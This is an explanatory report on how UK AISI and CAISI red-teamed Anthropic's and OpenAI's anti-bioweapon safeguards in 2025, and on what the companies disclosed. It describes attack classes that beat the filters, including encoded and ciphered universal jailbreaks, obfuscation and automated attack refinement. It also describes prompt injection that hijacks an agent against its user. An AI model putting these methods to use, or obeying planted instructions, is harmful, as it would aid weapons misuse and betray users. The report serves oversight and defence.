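# Joint disclosures by AI developers and government institutes of safeguard red-teaming in 2025

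## The companies, the two institutes and the safeguards they tested

In 2025 two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), red-teamed some widely used AI models from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Most of the targets were safeguards, the measures that stop people from using a model for harm, mainly for help with biological weapons. One test instead targeted the security of a ChatGPT product that acts on the web on a user's behalf.

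The public learned of the results mainly from the companies, so outsiders assessing how well the safeguards held depend largely on what the companies chose to disclose. Some results appeared in system cards, the reports on a model's tests and safeguards that developers publish at release. Others appeared in two company posts of 12 September 2025, which the institutes linked to.

### Two institutes without licensing power

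UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a British government body that tests advanced AI systems. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it took its current name and a narrower remit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, did not welcome the change. He told Fortune (2025) that the government no longer seemed to see bias and discrimination as a priority. The remit still includes red-teaming. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says this work is meant to equip governments with an understanding of AI's risks and to help leading developers strengthen their systems.

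CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after its 2023 executive order on AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed and restructured it in June 2025, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Its task also changed. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), President Trump assigned it to work with leading American developers and protect the private sector from AI security risks, including malicious cyber actors.

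Neither institute licenses models, so a company can release one without their approval and decides for itself whether to let them test it. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release testing. As eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out, a later review can still uncover problems, but too late to change the safeguards before launch. In the United States, the Trump administration was reportedly still only considering pre-clearance of new models in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

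The institutes have agreements with the companies instead. The US institute announced a memorandum of understanding with each company on 29 August 2024. Under the framework in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The two sides would also do joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The announcement contains no promise to publish results.

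These agreements have since changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company gave CAISI early access to the model under a "newly signed, updated agreement", which covers scientific collaboration and evaluations before and after deployment. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners and said it had renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to reflect Trump administration priorities, MeriTalk reported. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was probably part of that renegotiation, though the dates alone do not prove it.

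Less is public about how the British agreements arose. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), one of the two September posts, OpenAI says it was among the first companies to enter voluntary agreements with both institutes. The other post, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), mentions a separate agreement with each institute and says the work began as consultations and grew into access to models at several stages of development. Neither post gives the date or terms of the company's agreement with UK AISI.

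### How the safeguards work

A model that declines to help with a pathogen usually has several separate defences. The innermost is trained refusal. OpenAI trains its models to refuse all requests for help with weaponization, and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, meaning biology useful for both medicine and weapons. The models may still answer dual-use questions in general terms. Because this defence depends on the model's own behaviour, an attacker can defeat it with prompts that get the model to comply.

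The next safeguard is a set of filters, separate from the model, that check inputs and outputs. OpenAI runs two in sequence. The first is a fast classifier, a model that labels text as biology-related or not. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. Flagged text goes to a monitor, a slower reasoning model that matches it against OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats to determine whether the user may see it. The two filters scan user messages, calls to external tools and the final answer. OpenAI tuned them to miss as little as possible and accepts that they will sometimes block harmless work.

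Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company built them by first sorting uses of its models into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and a middle group that may be legitimate but relates to its threat models. From this list (the "constitution"), it generated artificial prompts and answers of each kind. It then trained language models on those examples to block harmful exchanges as they happen. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

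The outermost layer targets users more than individual answers. OpenAI scans conversations for signs that a user is trying to create a biological threat, has experts review suspicious ones, bans accounts, and in extreme cases may notify the police. Anthropic runs slower, more accurate checks after the model has answered. These cannot block an answer as it is given, but they can reveal attacks that the live filters missed. Both companies also run bug bounties, which invite selected outsiders to report attacks so that the company can fix the weakness.

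Layered safeguards help because an attacker has to get past all of them, as OpenAI's own figures for ChatGPT agent illustrate. On hard prompts from specialist red-teamers, training alone produced an acceptable response 87.9% of the time. On a different hard set, the monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous text. If the two failed independently, about 2% of such attempts would get past both. That figure illustrates the principle but doesn't estimate the real risk, because a good attacker will look for an input that defeats both layers at once.

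### The attacks and the testers' tools

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Neither company is very concerned about a jailbreak that yields only one answer. Biosecurity experts consulted by Anthropic stressed that AI would contribute mostly through repeated help with long, failure-prone processes, so the company does not design its ASL-3 deployment measures to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. OpenAI believes an attacker would have to keep probing a model for weeks or months.

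Someone in that position wants a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that works across many forbidden requests. The term doesn't specify how many layers of safeguards the attack defeats. Anthropic's definition covers attacks that reliably bypass both the model and the classifiers around it. OpenAI also counts "model-level" jailbreaks, which overcome the model's refusals even though the monitor still flags the result. A count of jailbreaks therefore means little unless the reader knows which layers they defeated. The model's remaining capability also matters, since Anthropic's red-teaming found jailbreaks that made the model markedly less capable, and a degraded model is unlikely to be of much use to a weapon-maker.

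To show testers what the safeguards are holding back, the companies lend them a helpful-only model, a version that also answers harmful requests. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it makes such versions by additional training after the main training run. A tester can ask the helpful-only model a question, ask the protected model the same question while attacking its safeguards, and compare the answers. Anthropic gave the government testers a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully guarded, so that they could develop an attack on an easy target and refine it against harder ones. Helpful-only models are themselves dangerous, and OpenAI counts protecting them from theft among its safeguards.

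ChatGPT agent can operate a web browser, run code in a terminal and draw on a user's accounts, such as Google Drive. This exposes it to agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. The user can therefore be the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. OpenAI calls agent hijacking "prompt injection" and warns that it could leak private data or trigger actions the user never intended. (Anthropic uses the same phrase for inputs that mislead its classifiers, which is a different problem.) To defend against hijacking, OpenAI trained the agent to ignore planted instructions and to ask the user before taking certain actions. At launch, it also restricted the terminal's network access and switched off the agent's memory.

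### Why so much came to depend on safeguards in 2025

A developer can defend releasing a model by arguing either that the model is too weak to help much with a catastrophe, or that it might help but its safeguards will prevent it from doing so. For biological weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI moved from the first argument to the second within about two months.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 22 May 2025 that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for dangerous capabilities, ties levels of protection to capability thresholds. The relevant threshold concerns a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.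 ASL-3 requires protections that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, along with stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic had released all earlier Claude models under ASL-2, the baseline, which includes training to refuse dangerous requests. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2, according to Anthropic's system card for the two models.

OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, the first release it treated as "High" in biology and chemistry. "High" is a level in its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy. For biology, it means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe harm. On 7 August OpenAI gave the same designation to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5. This was its first "High" release in biology through the API, which other firms use to build products. API access adds a difficulty because OpenAI cannot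 easily tell whether a suspicious request comes from a firm building on the API or from one of that firm's users.

Both companies described these steps as precautions. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and reserved the right to remove the protections if it did not. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that either of its systems had crossed the threshold. A flaw in the safeguards did not by itself mean that a novice could have built a weapon with the model's help, because the model might not have been capable enough. But the companies could no longer show that it wasn't, so they needed the safeguards to work.

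OpenAI claimed that, with its safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm" along the routes in its threat model. Measuring what the model knew could not settle that claim, so testers had to attack the safeguards and see which attacks succeeded. OpenAI conceded that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after release, but argued that the risk was small enough because jailbreaks would be hard to find, users would risk being banned, and it could fix the flaws quickly. It set out the full case in an internal report and published a summary without the details that could help an attacker. Testing those arguments in depth required internal access, which OpenAI was willing to give to the two institutes.

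### Chronology, May to December 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | UK AISI begins red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gives the month but no day. |
| 22 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. |
| June | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI. |
| July | CAISI and OpenAI work together on the security of ChatGPT agent. CAISI has early access and later attacks the released product. |
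| 17 July | OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent and treats it as High in biology and chemistry. |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5. Its system card mentions the updated agreement with CAISI. |
| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their posts on the work with both institutes. |
| 25 September | NIST publishes a short notice that refers readers to the two posts. |
| 19 November | OpenAI publishes excerpts from its contracts with third-party assessors, including the terms on which they may publish. |
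| December | UK AISI publishes a report on trends in advanced AI under its own name. |

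## Who wrote and approved the September 2025 accounts

The September 2025 accounts consist of four web pages. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a post about the testing. UK AISI and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, each published a short notice that refers readers to those posts. None of the four pages has an individual's byline.

| Publisher | Date in 2025 | Voice | Approximate length | Findings |
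|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 September | "We", for the company | 950 words | Several kinds of weakness in its classifiers |
| OpenAI | 12 September | "We", with "OpenAI" in many technical passages | 1,500 words | Weaknesses in ChatGPT agent and in the safeguards against biological misuse |
| AI Security Institute | 13 September | "We", for the institute | 190 words | None; confirms that the companies gave it in-depth access |
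| NIST | 25 September | Third person | 180 words | None in particular; credits CAISI's work with security improvements |

Readers can learn from the two government notices that the tests took place, that CAISI helped to identify security issues, and that both companies gave UK AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The notices leave out which models the institutes attacked, how many weaknesses the institutes found, how serious these were and whether any remained, so readers have to go to the companies for that information.

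In its notice, the AI Security Institute wrote that it was "pleased" that the two companies had shared insights into the work. It described their posts as an outline of how the institutes help companies find and fix vulnerabilities, and it neither confirmed nor disputed any particular item in them. (It also left the "AI" out of CAISI's full name, so it is possible that nobody at CAISI proofread the notice.)

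NIST went a little further, writing that the posts described "concrete security improvements" resulting from CAISI's research and evaluations. NIST thereby accepted that the improvements happened and that CAISI's work led to them. This is the closest thing to a government endorsement of the companies' accounts, although NIST is also the agency that gets credit for the improvements.

NIST added that CAISI had completed this work in partnership with UK AISI, which makes it hard to tell who did what. OpenAI's post is clearer, attributing the test of ChatGPT agent to CAISI and the test of the biological safeguards to UK AISI. Anthropic credits its findings to "government red-teamers" or to both institutes together, so a reader who wanted to check one of them would not know which institute to ask.

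UK AISI's list of blog posts dates its notice 13 September 2025. Tom Whittaker's article for the law firm Burges Salmon, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, gives the same date for the notice but dates the companies' posts 6 October. That must be wrong, because both posts are dated 12 September. UK AISI presents its notice as simultaneous with the posts ("Today, we're pleased"). The one-day gap may come from the time difference, since anything posted in California after 4 p.m. appears in London the next day. This is a guess, because neither company's post gives a time.

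No organisation co-signed another's text, so the accounts were not jointly authored. The testing was joint, and the companies and UK AISI published at roughly the same time. NIST's notice came almost two weeks later.

### The sentence about UK AISI's view

In one passage, OpenAI reports an institute's verdict on its safeguards, writing that "UK AISI's view is" that the safeguards of the full moderation system became substantially stronger over the course of the collaboration. Anthropic reports no similar verdict in its post, where it thanks the technical teams at both institutes but quotes neither. OpenAI also recounts what CAISI thought at one stage of the ChatGPT agent test, but as part of describing the test and not as an assessment of the product.

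The reported view is that the system was better at the end of the work than at the beginning, but a system can improve a great deal without becoming good enough.

OpenAI also does not make clear where UK AISI's view ends and its own begins. It writes that, towards the end, finding universal attacks on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. It then concludes that its monitoring would probably flag a malicious user who tried to develop such an attack, and that the user would eventually lose access. OpenAI does not label either statement "UK AISI's view", so they might be the institute's opinion or OpenAI's own interpretation of the institute's results.

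The difference matters because the conclusion about bans is the one that most supports OpenAI's case. The company had defended its releases partly by arguing that attackers would risk losing their accounts. But OpenAI had turned off account bans for the UK AISI team, so the testers could accumulate flags without being banned. The claim that a real attacker would have been caught is extrapolated from those flags. It may well be reasonable, but the post doesn't show that UK AISI made it.

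UK AISI probably saw the sentence about its view before publication, since it published an approving notice within a day and linked to the post. A company would also be foolish to risk damaging a relationship it wanted to keep by inventing or distorting a government partner's opinion. UK AISI has written that it never endorses the safety of a particular model, and the sentence stays within that limit because a comparison between May and August is not such an endorsement.

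All of this evidence is circumstantial. Linking to a post does not mean endorsing every sentence in it. UK AISI may have drafted the sentence, corrected it or merely let it pass, and any clearance may not have covered the claims that follow. The most serious gap is that outsiders cannot tell whether the institute held other, less favourable views that OpenAI left out, since a single favourable opinion means much less if the company could choose it from several. UK AISI did not repeat the opinion in its own notice.

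OpenAI's post opens in the first person, but its technical passages often refer to OpenAI by name, as in the statement that UK AISI "found and OpenAI triaged" more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Text that several organisations have edited often reads like this, but so does text that two employees of the same company have combined, so the wording is only weak additional evidence of who wrote the post.

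### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

In a post on 19 November 2025, OpenAI disclosed how it controls publication by the outside organisations that assess its models before release. These assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says it does this to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. An appendix to the post reproduces three passages from the contracts, which OpenAI calls illustrative.

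One passage lets an assessor use its own work for research, teaching or academic publication if the use is not commercial and does not reveal OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. The assessor must also submit the work for "review and approval in writing" before publishing or disclosing it.

Confidential information here includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the assessor created or discovered by using them. A model counts as unreleased if it is still unreleased on the proposed date of publication, so results obtained before a model's launch can stop being confidential once it launches. However, the definition also covers unreleased versions and snapshots. An assessor who attacked an early checkpoint, or a helpful-only model that the public will never use, would presumably still hold confidential results after the launch. UK AISI's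 work for OpenAI relied heavily on such systems, including helpful-only models and prototypes of the safeguards. If the same terms applied to the institute, much of what it learned would have stayed confidential unless OpenAI agreed to release it.

Another passage makes both the assessor's work product and the terms of the agreement confidential. An assessor who signed the agreement could not simply publish the clause, so outsiders depend on OpenAI for its wording.

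The remaining passage is less restrictive and seems to come from a different kind of agreement, since it refers to a "Researcher" where the others refer to a "Supplier". Most of its confidentiality duties end after two years, though trade secrets remain protected. It exempts non-commercial research based on the publicly available version of OpenAI's technology, without requiring approval. It also permits disclosures that the law requires, if the recipient tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. That exception could matter to a public body facing an information request. OpenAI does not say who signed which terms.

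OpenAI also doesn't state in the post whether any of these terms bind the institutes. The contracts concern third-party assessors, all of whom OpenAI offers to compensate, though some decline. CAISI and UK AISI appear separately, in a list of other ways the company works with outsiders that includes structured red-teaming and its advisory councils. A government institute working under a memorandum of understanding is not obviously a "Supplier", and its terms could be looser or stricter than these.

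The best evidence that some approval rule covered the institutes comes from OpenAI's reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The survey asked AI companies about outside testing before a release. OpenAI answered for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and named both institutes among the testers. It wrote that the British institute had examined the model's capabilities and an early version of the safeguards.

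The survey's next question was what the evaluators could publish. OpenAI replied that they were free to publish tests they ran independently on the released model. Results from the red-teaming period before release were under a non-disclosure agreement or needed prior approval. For system cards, OpenAI publishes excerpts that the two sides have agreed on or written together, but it has "the final say" on the content. It also shows evaluators any summary of their work that it plans to publish.

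These rules seem to have applied to the institutes too, since OpenAI had just named them as evaluators. But companies filling in the form had to select every arrangement that had occurred, so OpenAI may have been describing its terms with private testers. The reply also predates the September posts, and its statement about who has the final say concerns system cards. The reply makes it somewhat more likely that UK AISI saw the sentence about its view in advance, but doesn't prove it.

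A stronger option in the survey was to commit in advance to reproducing an independently written report in the model card without redactions. OpenAI did not select this option, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI did. Zhipu would not name its evaluators, which makes its commitment hard to check.

No comparable statement of Anthropic's terms has come to light, and its September post gives no rule on who may publish what.

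### How METR disclosed OpenAI's approval

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has been much more open about the limits on its independence. In a note on independence at the start of its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff "required review and approval of this post". METR received access to an early version of the model on 4 November and sent OpenAI a preliminary report for review ten days later.

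According to a footnote, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about safety or risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It was also free to publish any part of the work that depended only on access that had since become public. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

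METR's earlier report on GPT-5 also had a note on independence, and OpenAI lists that report among the work it reviewed before publication. Lucas Sato answered a reader's question about it on METR's behalf on the forum LessWrong. Sato wrote that METR had redacted details of a checklist of assurances it had asked OpenAI for, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. According to Sato, none of the redactions had affected the conclusions.

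The arrangement lasted. In June 2026, METR (2026) attached almost the same note and footnote to its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

METR's case shows that a company can hold a veto without using it, and that the understanding between the people involved can be narrower than the contract. METR describes a review for confidentiality and intellectual property, but OpenAI says it also reviews for factual accuracy. Checking accuracy gives a company more room to dispute a conclusion, even if OpenAI did not do so here.

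Neither institute attached a comparable note in September 2025. One was less necessary in their own notices, which contained no findings for a company to edit. It belonged in OpenAI's post, where a single line could have stated whether UK AISI had approved the account of its view.

### What the institutes will and won't publish

*AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) says that UK AISI will publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. The institute keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. It does not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback to companies, designate systems as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them.

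That policy doesn't mention a company veto. But "proprietary" could cover much of what a tester learns about unreleased safeguards, and the policy's sentence on publication doesn't specify who decides what is proprietary. An institute that wants continued access has a reason to accept the company's opinion, even if no agreement requires it to.

In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said the benefits of outside evaluation included independent verification of companies' claims and a constructive partner to help developers improve their systems. These two roles can conflict, because a partner can do its job by reporting only to the company, while verification is of little use to the public unless the verifier publishes something. The September notice reads like the work of a partner.

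According to the same essay, UK AISI also restricts commercially sensitive information to staff who need it, and uses code names for the main AI companies and for each pre-release test. These precautions are sensible for an organisation that handles unreleased models and ways of defeating their safeguards, but they also allow the existence of a test to stay secret until someone chooses to reveal it.

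Ministers have been just as guarded. In January 2026, they were asked in a parliamentary question whether UK AISI had received pre-release access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Kanishka Narayan (2026) declined to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute was testing or could access, citing commercial and security sensitivities, but said it aims to publish results where it can. In an earlier answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025) said the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023.

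In practice, UK AISI has sometimes been more forthcoming. Seven weeks before the minister's refusal, it published a post under its own name on how it had tested three Claude models, including Opus 4.5 before its release, for misalignment (behaviour at odds with what people intend). In September 2026 it published findings on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By those dates, then, it could evidently publish on named models from both companies, though it may have needed their consent.

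Besides publishing results, UK AISI uses its findings in its day-to-day dealings with AI companies, national security partners and counterparts abroad, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The people who can act on a weakness may therefore know far more than the public does, which helps get it fixed but gives outsiders no way to check a company's account.

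Much less information is available on the American side. NIST gave no publication terms when it announced the 2024 memoranda, and their texts could not be found. Even those texts might not show which terms applied to OpenAI in September 2025, because it had an updated agreement with CAISI by then. The terms of that agreement could not be found either.

Freedom-of-information requests have not so far revealed the terms of UK AISI's testing. One release, reported by Lagonsin (2026) in *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months*, concerns a memorandum between the British government and OpenAI. It showed that the technology department had run no trials under the memorandum in the seven months after its announcement. That finding concerns trials of AI projects, not UK AISI's testing.

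### Documented, inferred and unknown

| Question | Documented | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the findings? | Each company published its own post, in its own voice and without a byline. | Company staff drafted the posts. | Whether institute staff supplied or edited any passages. |
| Did the institutes approve the posts? | Both government notices link to them. Nobody co-signed. | UK AISI knew of the posts in advance and probably saw the sentence about its view. | Whether it could demand changes, and whether it agreed with the claims that follow that sentence. |
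| Do OpenAI's contract terms bind the institutes? | OpenAI requires written approval from some outside assessors and lists the institutes separately. | Some approval rule probably covered their work before release. | The rule's wording, and whether OpenAI ever used it to block a finding. |
| What may the institutes publish? | AISI publishes selected results and withholds proprietary and sensitive material. | UK AISI's arrangements leave some room for findings on named models. | Who has the last word when a company objects, and what rules apply to CAISI. |
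| What are Anthropic's terms? | Anthropic has a separate agreement with each institute. | Confidentiality duties cover the safeguard details it shared. | Whether Anthropic can review or block what the institutes publish. |

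## Anthropic's account of tests on Claude's classifiers

Anthropic's post of 12 September is about attacks on one safeguard, the Constitutional Classifiers that filter what users send to Claude and what it sends back.

### How the classifiers work

Anthropic writes the classifiers' constitution, a list of permitted and prohibited uses, in ordinary English. The chemical-weapons constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. It prohibits helping someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals, or produce them on a larger scale. The permitted categories are meant to keep the classifiers from blocking harmless chemistry.

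A helpful-only model writes the training examples. The researchers create more by translating them, paraphrasing them and combining them with known jailbreaks, and they also have a model invent new attacks. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without collecting real conversations in which people plan weapons.

In the original design, one classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads Claude's answer as it appears. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Training compares each estimate with the label for the whole answer, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer from its opening.

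Lowering a classifier's threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to human attackers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. With a later version, the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts fell from 86% to under 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and the compute needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

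### What the government testers received

Each institute tested several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic says the testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, but it doesn't say which versions had which weaknesses, so readers can't tell which weaknesses were present in a product the public was using.

Anthropic gave the testers prototypes of safeguards, which let them find weaknesses early enough for Anthropic to fix them before launch. Outsiders can attack only a released product, and by then someone else may already be exploiting the same weaknesses.

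Having models that ranged from unprotected to fully guarded also helped the testers work out which layer had stopped an attack. Members of the public often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. The testers used the helpful-only versions to measure how much harmful detail an attack had extracted and how much of the model's ability survived it.

The documents covered the design of the safeguards, the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about, and its detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. An outsider would have to guess at much of this. Without the policy, it can be hard to tell whether a worrying answer is a failure of the filter or something Anthropic meant to allow.

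Finally, the testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked. An ordinary user learns only whether an attempt was blocked, but the scores showed how close a blocked attempt came to getting through, so the testers could tell which ones were worth refining.

This level of access, which OpenAI roughly matched for UK AISI, affects what the results mean. A safeguard broken by people with the design documents and live scores won't necessarily soon be broken by an ordinary criminal. If the testers had tried hard and failed, that would be better evidence of the safeguard's strength than a failure by outsiders who tried as hard. To draw either conclusion, a reader needs to know how often the testers succeeded and how long it took them.

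### Five weaknesses and two kinds of repair

Anthropic gives five examples of what the testers found.

| Class of attack | Result | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Bypassed early classifiers entirely | Patched the weaknesses |
| Universal jailbreak using encoded exchanges | Evaded the standard detection methods | Restructured the design of the safeguards |
| Ciphers and character substitution | Evaded the classifiers | Improved its detection systems |
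| Input and output obfuscation | Produced universal jailbreaks tailored to these defences | Made targeted improvements to the filters |
| Automated attack refinement | Turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve the safeguards |

The list contains at least four universal jailbreaks, unless some examples overlap: one that used encoding, at least two that used obfuscation, and one from the automated system. These findings are serious by Anthropic's own standard, because its ASL-3 deployment measures are mainly meant to make effective universal jailbreaks rare. The list may be incomplete, since Anthropic offers it only as a set of examples.

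Most of the repairs dealt with particular weaknesses. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published in May with Claude Opus 4, explains how the company can make such repairs quickly. A language model writes many variations on a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic trains a new classifier on them. In one experiment, the company split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date and trained on variations of the older half. The success rate of attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. A new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and an hour or two to evaluate, though putting it into service could take days. The false-alarm rate also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions.

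That is good evidence that a patch can stop more than the exact prompt somebody reported, but weaker evidence that it can stop an attacker who switches to a different approach. Anthropic concedes that some attacks will get around patches and require new defences, which it expects to take weeks or months. The universal jailbreak that prompted the restructuring was evidently such an attack.

The September post doesn't describe the new design, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) probably does. The researchers found that attackers could exploit the old system because it judged prompts and answers separately, and each could look harmless on its own. Their replacement, an "exchange classifier", reads the answer together with the prompt. In the final version, a probe of Claude's internal activity, which takes very little compute, screens all exchanges and sends about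 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. It takes only 3.5% as much compute to run as the previous filters and refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

This may not be the restructuring that the government jailbreak prompted. Cunningham and colleagues say they found the weaknesses through "additional adversarial testing". They thank UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI in their acknowledgements for attacking various versions, but don't credit anyone with a particular finding.

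### What a case report can and cannot show

Although Anthropic wrote the post itself, it is reasonable to believe that the weaknesses existed, that the government testers found them, and that at least one led to a substantial redesign. A company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product, and in its notice, NIST also credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements.

Even an entirely honest developer's account of selected cases can't show how often attacks succeed, because it leaves out the failed attempts. It also can't show how much work an attack takes, since a universal jailbreak that one person found in an afternoon would look the same as one that took a team three months. Its list of repaired weaknesses doesn't show which weaknesses remain, including any that the testers found and the company chose not to mention.

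In its post, Anthropic doesn't give the number of weaknesses, the success rate of any attack, the hours spent or the size of the teams. It doesn't specify what each institute contributed. It also doesn't report any retest, in which the party that found a weakness tries again to see whether the repair works.

I think the missing retests are the most important gap, because they concern claims Anthropic does make. It says it has patched the prompt injection weaknesses, and that its systems can now recognise disguised content "regardless of encoding method". The second claim is very broad, and Anthropic publishes no test result with it. The institutes may well have tried their old attacks again, since they kept their access as the classifiers improved, but any results are not public.

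### The figures Anthropic published about other testers

In the May report, Anthropic gave much more information about a public challenge in which people attacked an earlier set of classifiers for chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. After answering seven questions, they needed at least three more hours for the last.

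Anthropic also explained why these figures might overstate the product's robustness. The classifiers it planned to deploy were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to bypass.

In another study in the same report, Anthropic tested how useful a successful jailbreak would be. It gave 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another had a helpful-only model, and the third had a protected model and a tool that ran an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the helpful-only group did significantly better than both. The study was small, with eight people in each group and only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade the model as badly.

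Nobody has published a comparable result for the institutes' universal jailbreaks. The data may exist, because Anthropic says the helpful-only versions made "precise harmful output scoring" possible.

The May report mentions external partners but names neither institute. According to Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025), both institutes tested Opus 4 before its release, as part of the assessment that led Anthropic to adopt ASL-3. A later Anthropic system card, apparently the one for Claude Opus 4.5, has a section on UK AISI's external testing and another called "ASL-4 red teaming with the CAISI". The CAISI section is among the results on biological risk, which suggests that CAISI was testing what the model could help with rather than whether the classifiers would block that help.

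The 2026 paper gives the fullest figures. Cunningham and colleagues asked paid red-teamers to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
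|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The production system has the lowest rate in the table, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the production system were no stronger than the previous one, and each query had the same small chance of success, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, for which the corresponding figure is just under 5%. However, the researchers changed the questions and the payments partway through, so even that comparison is not like for like. The table alone doesn't prove that the new design is stronger, though I think it probably is.

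There is also an important footnote. Although nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues disclose that expert red-teamers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in the table therefore means only that this group of testers found none. (Anthropic's claim that nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak concerns the later production system.)

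The paper doesn't identify these experts. The description would fit the government teams, one or both of which had built an automated attack system by September 2025, but it could also fit others. The experts succeeded where the participants in a large bounty programme had failed, so the bounty results can't replace figures for expert testing, which makes the lack of those figures more serious.

### The nuclear classifier

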